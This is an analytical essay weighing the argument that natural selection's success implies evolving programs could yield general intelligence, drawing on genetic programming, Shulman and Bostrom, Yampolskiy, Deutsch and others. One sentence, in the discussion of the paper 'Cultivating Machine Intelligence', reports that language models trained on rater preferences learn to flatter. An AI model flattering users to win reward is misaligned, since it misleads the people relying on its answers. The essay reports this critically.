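# Biological evolution as evidence that unguided program evolution could produce general intelligence

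## What the argument claims

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence starts from the premise that natural selection produced human intelligence with no designer and no foresight. A computer can run the same sort of process on programs by copying them, changing the copies at random, keeping whichever do best, and repeating. According to the argument, this process could in time produce general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and do almost any mental task that a human can. Nobody would have to understand intelligence beforehand, since it first evolved without anyone understanding it.

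Since at least the 1970s, writers have used biological evolution to argue in print that machines could have general intelligence, though in different ways. Some take evolution as a sign that clever engineers will produce intelligence, since a mindless process did. Others expect evolution itself to produce it when run on fast enough computers. Only the second argument is about unguided program evolution, and it rests on different premises from the first.

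### Selection in nature and in code

Natural selection needs only a population of things that copy themselves, in which the copies resemble their parents imperfectly and some of the differences affect how many copies come next. For example, a beetle that birds find slightly harder to see leaves more offspring on average. The offspring inherit its colouring, and after enough generations most of the beetles have it. The next small improvement then builds on that one. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, call these conditions variation, differential reproduction and inheritance, and point out that the logic seems to hold for any system that has all three.

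People tried to act on this idea almost as soon as there were computers. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could copy itself and pass on its mutations. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested training a program by mutating it and having a human experimenter judge the results, which he tried with little success. According to Taylor and colleagues, Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first substantial experiments at Princeton between 1953 and 1956. In his simulations, patterns of numbers formed spontaneously, copied themselves and in some cases became parasites on one another.

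After Barricelli, most researchers had a more modest aim and used evolution as a practical tool for optimisation. The older ambition returned in the 1980s as artificial life, the study of computer systems in which programs or simulated creatures copy themselves, vary and compete. Many researchers in the field hope for open-ended evolution, which never stops producing new and more complex forms.

The practical tool is the evolutionary algorithm, a procedure that repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. When the candidates are themselves computer programs, the method goes by the name of genetic programming. A tutorial page from the company Genetic Programming Inc., *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, follows a toy case through one generation. The goal is a program whose output equals x² + x + 1 for every x between −1 and 1. Whoever sets up the run supplies the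 raw material, in this case the variable x, some numerical constants and the four operations of arithmetic. They also supply a fitness function, the rule that scores candidates and so decides which ones leave copies. The score here is the area between the candidate's curve and the target curve, so that a low score is good and zero is perfect. The computer then throws together four programs at random:

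| Random program | Error | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 0.67 | Passes unchanged into the next generation; also becomes a parent |
| x² + 1 | 1.00 | Becomes a parent |
| 2 | about 1.7 | Mutates into the constant 1, with an error of 1.00 |
| x | 2.67 | Leaves no offspring |

In crossover, the counterpart of sex, the computer swaps a randomly chosen piece of one parent with a randomly chosen piece of the other. Written out in full, the second program is (x × x) + 1. Replacing its first x with the piece "x + 1" from the first program gives ((x + 1) × x) + 1, which multiplies out to x² + x + 1. The error is now zero, so the run stops, although no person or part of the procedure solved for the answer.

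Real runs use thousands or millions of programs, and the tutorial calls its perfect answer after one generation contrived. The programming handbook *Clever Algorithms* notes that someone who already had the target formula would not need the method; in practice, a program's score comes from data or from how well it does some job. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the method as a random process, like nature, that can never guarantee results.

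### Moravec's birds and Chalmers's two premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) compared intelligence to flight in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, he wrote, and animals now show the same of intelligence. He justified the comparison by arguing that the number of ways to assemble a device grows exponentially with the number of its parts. Any process that has to try out possibilities can therefore reach complex designs only in stages, by making small assemblies first and combining them into larger ones. This constraint applies to both evolution and engineers. Moravec concluded that if evolution reached a design under it, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly hard.

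Moravec thought AI, like early aviation, was held back by a lack of power. With enough of it, he remarked, even a shingle will fly. He thought computers were up to a million times too slow to match a human nervous system. But that figure covers only the power needed to run a brain that already exists. Finding one by variation and selection also requires running and testing a vast number of failures, which the figure leaves out. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a set of notes in the files of the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, disputes even the more modest claim about computing power, saying that the ideas AI then had might fall short of human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power.

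The flight comparison also supports one reading of the argument much more than the other. It is decent evidence that engineers can match evolution by other means, but very little evidence that evolution on a computer would work, because nobody bred aeroplanes. The first ones copied birds' high wings and tail-down landings, and progress came, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, from shedding "our knowledge of birds, one feather at a time". Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* raises the worry that flying machines might have had to come about as birds did, from a large population of blueprints tweaked after each generation of crashes, but this proved unnecessary.

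The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in its shortest form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has just two premises:

1. "Evolution produced human-level intelligence."
2. "If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI (before long)."

It follows that there will be human-level AI before long, which for Chalmers means within centuries, unless disasters prevent it or people decide not to build it. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution needed no prior intelligence or forethought, so humans, who have both, should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster. He lists several possible objections: evolution may have had help from a superior intelligence, involved processes that are not mechanical, taken a history too complicated for anyone to repeat, or been enormously lucky.

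Chalmers responds by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. This makes the argument neater but the first premise easier to dispute. Hardly any biologist would have rejected the original premise, which stated a fact of natural history. The revised premise is a claim about odds, and anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky has to reject it. The worry about an unrepeatable history remains an objection to the second premise. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, and he leaves the method open, mentioning artificial evolution alongside brain emulation, machine learning and direct programming.

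### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pulled the two readings apart and wrote out the premises of each. They call the first the argument from problem difficulty. In slightly simplified wording it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
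3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long, by whatever method. The second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the other two with one about hardware:

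- Before long, computers will be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, as much cumulative optimisation as natural selection carried out in the course of our evolution.

Here the conclusion is that running evolutionary algorithms will yield results comparable to some of evolution's own, human-level intelligence among them.

"Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. A fitness landscape helps to picture this. It maps every possible genome or program to its fitness, with similar designs placed near each other. Small random changes plus selection can climb a landscape that slopes steadily up towards good designs, but they do hardly better than guessing if the good designs are isolated spikes on a plain. The toy run had a slope of sorts,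 since x + 1 scored better than x and also contained a piece of the answer. Nobody knows the shape of the landscape for general intelligence, and our own existence is poor evidence about it, because any creature able to ask will find that intelligence evolved on its planet.

The third premise of the problem-difficulty version assumes that engineers can match what evolution achieved. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats the difficulty of a problem for evolution as an upper bound on its difficulty, and argues that people who search with theory and planning should find it much easier. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were all relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for an industrial civilisation. But engineers lack evolution's enormous populations and countless generations, so the size of the speed-up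 may vary from problem to problem.

Evolution's history cannot show how much better AI researchers would be than evolution at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that optimism about the researchers needs independent evidence, or the argument is circular. Someone optimistic enough to think researchers would solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution would not need the evolutionary argument.

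The evolutionary-algorithms version does not require the same confidence in human ingenuity. Its hardware premise seems checkable by arithmetic, but Shulman and Bostrom tried the calculation and doubt that the premise holds. The argument also makes a less obvious assumption, that the same amount of optimisation would produce the same results in a computer as it did on Earth. That may be wrong even if the machines are fast enough. Organisms evolved in a rich physical world full of other organisms, and their genomes may tolerate random changes better than program code does. Evolution on Earth also kept producing new adaptations, whereas simulated evolution might stall.

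*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), a recent statement of the strong view, builds on Richard Dawkins's idea that Darwinian selection will arise wherever there is replication with variation. It concludes that evolution works in digital systems "with the same creative force" as in biological ones. Work on evolutionary computation and artificial life shows that selection runs on computers, but whether it has the same force there is the main point in dispute. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report by people equally enthusiastic about the method, also calls biological evolution the only design process that has led to general intelligence. But it also lists what the computer versions lack, including open-endedness, major transitions in design and the co-evolution of species, and it concedes that researchers don't know which features of biology give it its advantages.

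### Possible, likely, affordable

Supporters often call human intelligence an existence proof, a real case showing that something is possible. This is correct, but the argument needs more, because an existence proof alone does not show what resources the process took or how likely it is to happen again.

The evolutionary-algorithms version makes three claims, each of which depends on a different premise. The first claim is that an unguided process *can* produce human-level intelligence, which follows from the first premise, that evolution did it. Extending this from animals to programs also requires assuming that a computer could carry out everything in the process, which Chalmers expresses with the word "mechanically". The second claim is that such a process is *likely* to succeed, which is the second premise, non-hardness. The third is that people can get enough computing power to run it,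 which is the hardware premise.

The computation needed to evolve human-level intelligence depends on how likely evolution is to produce it. Suppose one run on the scale of Earth's history takes an amount of computation C and has a probability p of ending in human-level intelligence. The existence of humans shows only that p is not zero. If runs are independent, the expected number needed for one success is 1/p, so the expected computation is C/p. This amounts to two Earths' worth of evolution if p is one half, and a billion Earths' worth if p is one in a billion. No plausible advance in hardware could make up that difference. Shulman and Bostrom likewise warn that if the second premise were false, one would have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets.

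Moravec merges the three claims in a single sentence. He concludes from the existence of intelligent animals that people can match them in about the time that other technologies took. This moves from the claim that intelligence can be produced to the claim that it can be produced in a practical amount of time, without addressing how likely that is.

### Degrees of guidance

"Unguided" is a matter of degree, because a person can guide the variation (which changes to try), the target (what counts as doing well), or both. In nature, nobody chooses either. A dog breeder chooses the target but not the mutations. Most evolutionary algorithms work the same way. The changes are random, but a person writes the fitness function, whose purpose, according to *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, is "to specify what the human wants".

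In this argument, evolution is unguided if it works by copying, random variation and selection, and no agent chooses the variations for their expected effect. Ordinary genetic programming qualifies, even though a person writes the target it selects for. Search is guided when a person or a model proposes changes that are likely to help. Turing's scheme was a borderline case because he allowed mutations "random or otherwise". Barricelli's later work was closer to nature. When two of his numerical organisms tried to reproduce into the same space, they played a simple game for it, and the winner reproduced.

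The person who set up the toy run also guided it by choosing the operations that programs could use. With only addition and subtraction, no program could have contained x², however long the run went on.

Engineers can save much work by choosing a target. Evolution "was not aiming" at human intelligence, as Shulman and Bostrom put it. Much of its selection went into other things, such as the race between parasites and immune systems, and the benefits of bigger brains often didn't outweigh the extra energy and slower growth they required. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder.

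But this is no longer the process known to have produced general intelligence. Natural selection never scored organisms for general intelligence, and a rule that does so is much harder to write than one that measures the area between two curves. Artificial-life systems that simply let programs compete to survive don't need such a rule, but nothing in them favours intelligence over other traits, such as faster self-copying.

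## Supporters and critics of the argument

Almost everyone who writes about the argument accepts that evolution produced human intelligence. They disagree about whether anyone could repeat the process on a computer, and whether it matters. Supporters think people could do it with a small fraction of the resources nature used. Critics reply that programmers have been trying to evolve software since the 1950s with little success. The physicist David Deutsch and some artificial-life researchers suspect that evolution involves something nobody yet understands. Others expect engineers to build AI by entirely different means, in which case evolution's history is of little use for predicting how or when.

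### Repeating evolution for less

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, turned to evolution because programming by hand looked too slow. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need about fifty years if they discarded nothing. He suggested building a simple "child machine" instead and educating it. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would have to try many. The machine's structure would serve as the hereditary material, changes to it would be the mutations, and the experimenter's judgement would replace natural selection.

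Turing hoped that an experimenter building and testing machines would make progress faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, since a slightly better animal leaves only slightly more offspring, whereas an experimenter can often compare two machines after a few tests. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation, because if he finds the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that will fix it. Faster testing keeps the process unguided, since the changes are still random, but choosing the changes makes it a guided search. So someone who wants to show what unguided evolution can do can't use a good part of the speed-up Turing expected.

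Program evolution would also only need to produce a good learner, which is presumably easier than producing the equivalent of an educated adult. Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) point out in *Born to Learn* that people learn to read, drive and play musical instruments, although none of these activities existed while the human brain was evolving. Evolution produced a general ability to learn, and people acquired these skills later. The drawback of evolving learners is that each candidate takes a lot of computation to test, because it has to go through a whole course of learning to show how well it learns.

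Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2008 that people could repeat evolution's progress much faster and with far less computation. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he accepted that evolution's full resources are far out of reach. But he thought the key insights for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, so the computation need not cover most of the history of life. He also saw promise in scoring candidates with pure intelligence tests, designed so that every small improvement raises the score slightly.

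Shulman and Bostrom list many other inefficiencies of natural selection that engineers could avoid, besides the large amount of selection for traits unrelated to intelligence. Evolving the molecules that cells use to handle energy may have taken a large share of all selection so far, but computers run on electricity and don't need them. In very dangerous environments, animals often die before the benefits of a better ability to learn outweigh its drawbacks. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and natural selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Populations also get stuck in local optima, designs that every small change makes worse even though much better ones exist further away. An engineer who noticed this could encourage more exploration or change the tests used to select programs.

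Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that the argument from evolutionary algorithms might require a saving of as many as 30. If so, even a saving of 25 would leave the computation required 100,000 times too large.

There are also reasons to doubt some of the savings in computation. Eric Baum, whose 2004 work Shulman and Bostrom cite, argued that evolution had made progress relevant to AI before nervous systems existed, because the organisation of the genome is a valuable way of representing designs. An estimate that counts only evolution since the first neuron omits that progress, which would have to be supplied some other way. Other savings require guidance. A procedure that learns which mutations tend to kill, and stops proposing them, is no longer unguided. Only the savings from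 a better target or a test that needs less computation remain fully available to unguided evolution.

The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed a research programme along these lines. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) contrasts it with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and someone eventually has to combine them. He lists dozens of candidate building blocks, from attention mechanisms to forms of memory. He worries more about combining them than inventing them, because a component that works well with some parts may fail with others, and assembling the whole machine might take a huge team years or decades.

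An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would find the components and fit them together by itself. Clune divides the work into three "pillars": searching for good neural-network architectures (the arrangement of a network's parts), searching for the learning algorithms by which a network changes with experience, and generating the environments in which networks learn. He considers the third the hardest and least studied. The proposal aims to automate as much of the search as possible but doesn't depend on blind mutation, so an AI-GA could be much more guided than biological evolution was.

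Clune supports this with the history of machine learning. Researchers in computer vision first tried to program whole systems by hand. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let the algorithm learn the entire system, which worked better. He expects the same to happen to the design of learning systems. By 2019, automated searches had found network designs that set records on two image-recognition benchmarks.

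Clune also calls learning as much as possible the only approach "that we are certain can work", since Darwinian evolution has already done it. This claims too much for the existence proof. Evolution on Earth certainly worked, but it took an amount of computation that Clune himself describes as unfathomable. An AI-GA would be an abstraction of evolution that needs far less computation, and he says that how to make one is an open question. Nobody yet knows which parts of evolution can be left out, so the same certainty doesn't extend to an AI-GA. His forecast is more guarded. He thinks AI-GAs are more likely than the manual approach to reach general AI first, but with high uncertainty.

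In 2026, *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* supported the argument for a different reason. It argues that current AI training rewards stand-ins for what people want. For example, human raters prefer confident, agreeable answers, so a language model learns to flatter. Evolution had no such score for organisms to exploit. As an alternative, the paper proposes RECLAIM, a population of small computing units that mutate blindly and compete for a limited supply of computing energy, with no reward for pleasing anyone. Units that run out dissolve. The paper predicts that analogical reasoning, specialised brain-like regions and curiosity will appear on their own.

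*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* offers a theoretical framework, and the experimental support it cites is modest. In 2011 work by Stanley and Lehman, programs had to navigate mazes where heading straight for the exit led to dead ends. Selecting programs for new behavior worked better than selecting them for getting close to the exit. This is good evidence that pursuing a goal directly can backfire, but the range of possible behaviors in a maze is vastly smaller than the space of possible minds. The paper also concedes that its energy rule is a designed selection criterion. A person still decides what the rule rewards, even if that is efficient information processing.

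RECLAIM, which treats arms races as one of the drivers of intelligence, is also hard to reconcile with Shulman and Bostrom, who count the arms race between parasites and immune systems among evolution's wasted efforts. Supporters of artificial evolution can't all be right about what to cut, and cutting the wrong thing will leave a process that uses less computation but doesn't produce general intelligence.

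### The record of evolved software

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) traces his interest in the subject to a 2016 April Fools' joke. He announced on social media that Google was laying off programmers because evolving neural networks would now write most of its software, and a few journalists asked for interviews. It wasn't obvious to non-experts why the story was absurd, and a quick search turned up no definitive explanation.

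His thesis is that nobody has evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human assistance. A program counts as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. Lines of code would be a poor measure, since a long program may just repeat something simple. "From scratch" means that the run doesn't begin with an existing version of the program, although it may use existing software interfaces. Unusually, "without human assistance" refers to the human programmer in the comparison, who works alone or in a team that spends an equivalent amount of time, such as two people working forty minutes each.

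This leaves open how much help the evolutionary algorithm may have. Someone must at least choose the instructions that programs can use and write the fitness function, and a hundred well-chosen test cases give a run considerable help. Still, the one-hour standard is low, and Yampolskiy finds nothing in the literature that meets it. He looked at surveys of "human-competitive" results, the ones researchers in the field are proudest of, and concluded that all the results were optimisations rather than new software.

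To find out what this says about evolution, he imagines Charles Darwin making his discovery today, with a full knowledge of computer science. He asks what Darwin would have predicted, and what would have counted against the theory:

| Prediction | Bearing on the theory | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated evolution will produce artefacts about as complex as nature's | For | False |
| Scientists will run evolutionary algorithms indefinitely, because the output stays interesting | For | False |
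| Representative simulations will not produce results like nature's | Against | True |
| Researchers will be unable to evolve software or other complex, novel artefacts | Against | True |
| Nobody will run long-term projects, because the output soon stops improving | Against | True |
| Educated people will know the longest-running evolutionary algorithm and the most complex evolved one | For | False |
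| Even schoolchildren will know the most complex digital organism | For | False |

The table contains fewer independent facts than it seems to. If simulations don't match nature's complexity, that single observation counts as both a failed prediction in favour and a successful prediction against. The two rows about long runs also count one observation twice. Fame among schoolchildren reflects publicity as much as scientific success. The two remaining findings are that evolved programs are simple and that longer runs bring diminishing returns. Both are worth taking seriously, but they count against the theory of evolution only if the simulations represent it properly, which is part of what people disagree about.

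Yampolskiy considers six explanations for the failure:

- Thousands of researchers might all have programmed Darwin's idea incorrectly, which he finds highly unlikely.
- The algorithms might leave out part of the theory. In that case, he says, critics should specify the missing part and simulate it.
- The simulated environments might be too simple. He doubts this, because the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are already very complex.
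- Computers might be too slow or have too little memory.
- Software might be unsuited to evolution, because no gradual path of improvements leads to a good program.
- Darwin's theory might be incomplete or wrong, an extraordinary claim that he would consider only after discarding the others.

His answer about environments is too hasty. A complex virtual world affects selection only if the evolving programs operate in it and their success depends on how they deal with it. That isn't the case in the small programming exercises he criticises.

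Yampolskiy thinks a lack of computing power very likely explains why program evolution has achieved so much less than biological evolution. He compares it to neural networks, which date from 1943 but still performed so much worse than brains until about 2010 that one could reasonably have asked why. More data and computing power accounted for much of their later improvement, along with better engineering and a few new algorithms. But evolution needs vastly more computing power. After reviewing several estimates, including one of about 10^50 operations for the evolution of humans, Yampolskiy concludes that the necessary power is nowhere near available and may never be. He also asks how a fitness function could score a candidate operating system without people to try it out, since relying on people would slow down every generation.

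At the end of the paper, however, he gives another reason. He writes that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, and that searches that proceed by small improvements fail in such a space. Faster machines should gradually overcome a lack of computing power, but they will hardly help if there is no gradual path to good programs.

Yampolskiy had earlier argued that if the second diagnosis is right and gradual paths don't exist for programs, the accepted explanation of the origin of species must be wrong too. He reasoned that animals are solutions to the problems in their environments, just as programs are solutions to computing problems. His conclusion doesn't follow, because the shape of a fitness landscape depends on how a genome or a programming language encodes its designs. A small genetic change may make a leg slightly longer, while a missing bracket can stop a program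 from running at all. Perhaps the landscape is fairly smooth for genomes and jagged for code, in which case Darwin was right even though genetic programming lacks gradual paths to follow.

The failure of small runs is, taken alone, very weak evidence about evolution at planetary scale, because we would expect them to fail whether or not evolution could produce general intelligence with a planet's worth of computation. The runs were tiny. John Koza, who established genetic programming in the 1990s, described a run of 28.8 days on a thousand-node machine as extraordinarily long. By the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, a year on the fastest supercomputer of their day would have covered about half a minute of the billion years they allowed for the evolution of nervous systems.

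Small runs can still provide evidence of how quickly the required computation grows with program length, which determines whether faster hardware could make artificial evolution practical. Suppose computers became 10^15 times more powerful. In a language with eight instructions, a search no better than guessing needs eight times as much computation for each added instruction, so the extra power would allow programs only about 17 instructions longer. If the required computation grew only with the square of the program's length, the same power would allow programs about 30 million times longer.

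Yampolskiy compares the gains from bigger computers to those of random search. But selection did far better than random search in an example that he ridicules. In a system by Becker and Gottschlich, evolving a program that printed "hi" took 5,700 generations, and one that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200. That is about a thousand times as many generations for fifteen more characters. Guessing the longer text blindly, even with only 26 letters and a space to choose from, would have taken more than 10^21 times as many attempts as guessing the shorter one. However, printing a known text is about the easiest case, because a fitness function can give credit for each correct letter, and two results are too few to establish a trend. A steep rise in the computation needed across many harder problems would be much better evidence against evolution at scale than any list of things nobody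 has evolved yet.

Yampolskiy also cites a mathematical limit that Rylander, Soule and Foster proposed, based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Computers usually get their "random" numbers from a fixed formula, so an entire evolutionary run is the output of one fairly short program. Its complexity is therefore limited, and Rylander and colleagues infer that longer runs must eventually stop producing new solutions. But even a one-line program can keep producing new output forever, for example by counting upwards from 1. Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how long a program takes to run, so a low value doesn't rule out output that is useful and took an enormous amount of work to find.

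### What the programmer puts in

Deutsch accepts that natural selection creates knowledge, in a broad sense that includes the genetic information that makes a wing good for flying. The podcast episode *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge* summarises his position as a "two sources hypothesis", in which natural selection and human minds are the only sources of knowledge in the known universe. According to *Ceilings and Horizons*, adilzeshan's essay on Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, genetic variation is random, while people create new ideas through conjecture. Human explanations, unlike genetic knowledge, can also apply far beyond the problem they started from.

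Deutsch suspects that when an evolutionary algorithm solves a problem nobody had solved before, the knowledge usually comes from the programmer rather than from simulated natural selection. His example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is a robot that learns to walk by artificial evolution. Before the run starts, people have built legs suited to walking, written a specialized language of subroutines for moving them, and decided what counts as walking well. Evolution may then do little more than adjust the details of a human design.

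Deutsch proposes a test that starts with a robot that is used for some practical job and can already walk. Its program is replaced with random numbers, which then mutate through the kinds of errors that processors make anyway. The process can be simulated for any length of time. If the robot ever walks better than it did with the initial random program, Deutsch would admit that he was mistaken.

This objection is useful because answering it requires explaining where the knowledge came from. The toy run in genetic programming succeeded partly because its programmer included multiplication among the ingredients. But supplying ingredients isn't the same as supplying the answer. A dictionary contains nearly every word of a new novel, but its editors didn't write the novel. We'd need to know how much of the search the programmer's choices saved, which must vary a lot between experiments.

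*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes about surprising results from researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life. These results are some evidence against Deutsch, since a programmer who is surprised by a solution didn't deliberately put it there. They aren't conclusive, because people can build knowledge into a system without foreseeing everything that follows from it.

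Any improvement in Deutsch's robot test would refute him by his own standard, but failure would have at least two possible explanations. Artificial evolution may be unable to create knowledge, or ordinary machine code may be a terrible medium for it. Engineers designed processors for other purposes, whereas life's way of encoding designs has its own evolutionary history, which is close to Baum's point about the genome. If much of evolution's achievement lies in that encoding, Deutsch is right that programmers who supply a good one contribute a lot, and Legg's discount for skipping the early history of life is too large.

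Many artificial-life researchers also suspect that something is missing, though they don't necessarily accept Deutsch's theory of knowledge. Soltoggio and colleagues say that intelligent software did not evolve as easily as people had first hoped, for reasons that researchers don't completely understand. They suspect that early algorithms were too simple and computers too slow. They add that our understanding of natural evolution is also incomplete, because nobody knows which steps towards intelligence were the most difficult. Kevin Kelly argues in *Out of Control* that to make artificial evolution as creative as nature, we must either give it immense periods of time that we don't have, or add further creative aspects of natural evolution, "if they are indeed there".

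The argument depends on the doubtful assumption that program evolution would include every essential ingredient of natural evolution. Someone can blame any failure on a missing ingredient, so the idea is testable only when somebody names the ingredient and tries adding it. Soltoggio and colleagues mention several candidates, including the way genes translate into bodies and the avoidance of selection goals that lead the search into dead ends. If one of them is essential, matching the amount of computation in natural evolution won't be enough.

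### Engineering by another route

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, accepts the human brain as proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible in principle, and he expects people to build it eventually. But he rejects using biological quantities to predict when. His essay is an imaginary dialogue. In a scene set around 2006, an unnamed character adds up all the computation done by brains before modern humans appeared, gets about 10^43 operations, and concludes that AGI isn't coming any time soon.

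A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue believes he has corrected Moravec's mistake of counting the computation needed to run a brain but not the computation needed to invent one. Yudkowsky answers that both estimates fail because brains and AGI will use computation very differently, as will evolution and human researchers. He draws an analogy to energy. A human brain uses around 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could first draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless. He argues that comparing computation is more tempting only because we know less about the details.

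In Yudkowsky's account, the computing power needed for AGI falls as people learn more about how to build it, while the available computing power rises. AGI becomes possible when the available power meets the requirement. Biology provides a single data point, for a process with no foresight, and Yudkowsky says nobody knows how much computing power would be needed at other levels of knowledge.

This is a strong objection to using evolution's computation to estimate when engineered AI will arrive. It is weaker against the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because these algorithms work much as evolution does, by making variants, testing them and keeping the best. Both processes would use computation for similar things, although converting neural activity into an equivalent number of program tests still takes guesswork. Evolution's total could also serve as an upper bound if evolution wasn't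 lucky, since people who understand something about intelligence shouldn't need more computation than a blind process did.

The best-known estimate of this kind is a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors. It averaged several biologically based estimates of the computation AGI would need. One of these, the evolution anchor, estimated the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judged that AI had progressed fairly smoothly with computing power, as Cotra assumed, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. But her central date in the 2050s looked about twenty years too late. Her biggest error was assuming that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

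That record counts against Yudkowsky's blanket dismissal of biological estimates, but it doesn't support the evolution anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible guess, based on a single human brain, would have barely changed the forecast. The progress came from giant data centres and from algorithms that researchers discovered. If anything, this fits the view that engineers will reach general intelligence by their own route, and that their knowledge matters as much as their hardware.

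Shulman and Bostrom concede that anyone optimistic enough about AI programmers doesn't need the evolutionary argument. The argument from problem difficulty also fails if engineers can't solve problems that evolution found easy, so it is useful only in a middle range of assumptions about engineers' ability. The more directly we can see what engineers are able to build, the less we need evidence from evolution. Their progress does little to show whether an *unguided* process could do the same.

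### Five questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, on which there is at least some evidence:

1. **Did human intelligence evolve easily or by luck?** People who hope to repeat evolution cheaply need it to have been fairly easy, or the cost of failed attempts will swamp their savings.

2. **How much computation did biological evolution carry out?** The answer sets the starting price from which Legg and Shulman and Bostrom subtract their savings. Yudkowsky would accept an exact figure and still deny that it helps to predict engineered AI.

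3. **What did the natural environment contribute?** Yampolskiy thinks existing virtual worlds are complex enough, while Clune regards making good environments as the hardest part of his programme. If intelligence needs a world nearly as rich as ours, somebody has to pay for simulating it.

4. **Can small random changes improve program code?** If they can, the poor record of evolved software may reflect a shortage of computing power. If code is too brittle, faster computers won't help much, whatever is true of genomes.

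5. **Why do artificial-life systems stop producing novelty?** They may simply be too small, in which case supporters can wait for better hardware. If they stall for some other reason, Deutsch and the researchers who suspect a missing ingredient have a stronger case.

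## Whether human intelligence evolved easily or by luck

How much computation it would take to repeat evolution depends heavily on how often evolution produces human-level intelligence. Intelligence evolved on Earth, the only planet we know has life, but we couldn't have found ourselves on a planet where it didn't.

Shulman explains the difficulty by comparing intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar evolved on almost no planets with life, we'd be surprised to find it on ours, so its presence here is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same inference fails for intelligence, because planets without it have nobody to notice its absence. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only situations containing observers are observed. Shulman and Bostrom give an extreme example in which only one planet with life in 10^1000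 produces human-level intelligence. Even then, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved among its own ancestors.

### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what we can learn from the bare fact that we exist. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all members of evolved civilisations. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

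Suppose that a million planets have life, and that we give equal credence to two hypotheses. If intelligence is easy to evolve, 100,000 of these planets produce a civilisation. If it is hard, exactly one does. To keep things simple, all civilisations have the same population. We then take into account that we belong to one:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with a civilisation | 100,000 | 1 |
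| Credence at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Credence under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Credence under SIA | 99.999% | 0.001% |

Under SSA, our credences don't change if the reference class is members of civilisations, because all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true. Under SIA, we multiply each credence by the number of observers in our position, which makes "easy" 100,000 times as likely as "hard".

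Under SSA, we can still learn from traits that weren't necessary for observers to evolve. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth then makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

The main weakness of SSA is that its answer depends on the reference class, and SSA doesn't specify which class is right. If we count every animal with some awareness as an observer, an observer is no longer guaranteed to belong to a civilisation. A randomly chosen observer is much more likely to belong to one if intelligence evolves easily, so SSA would then strongly favour "easy" as well.

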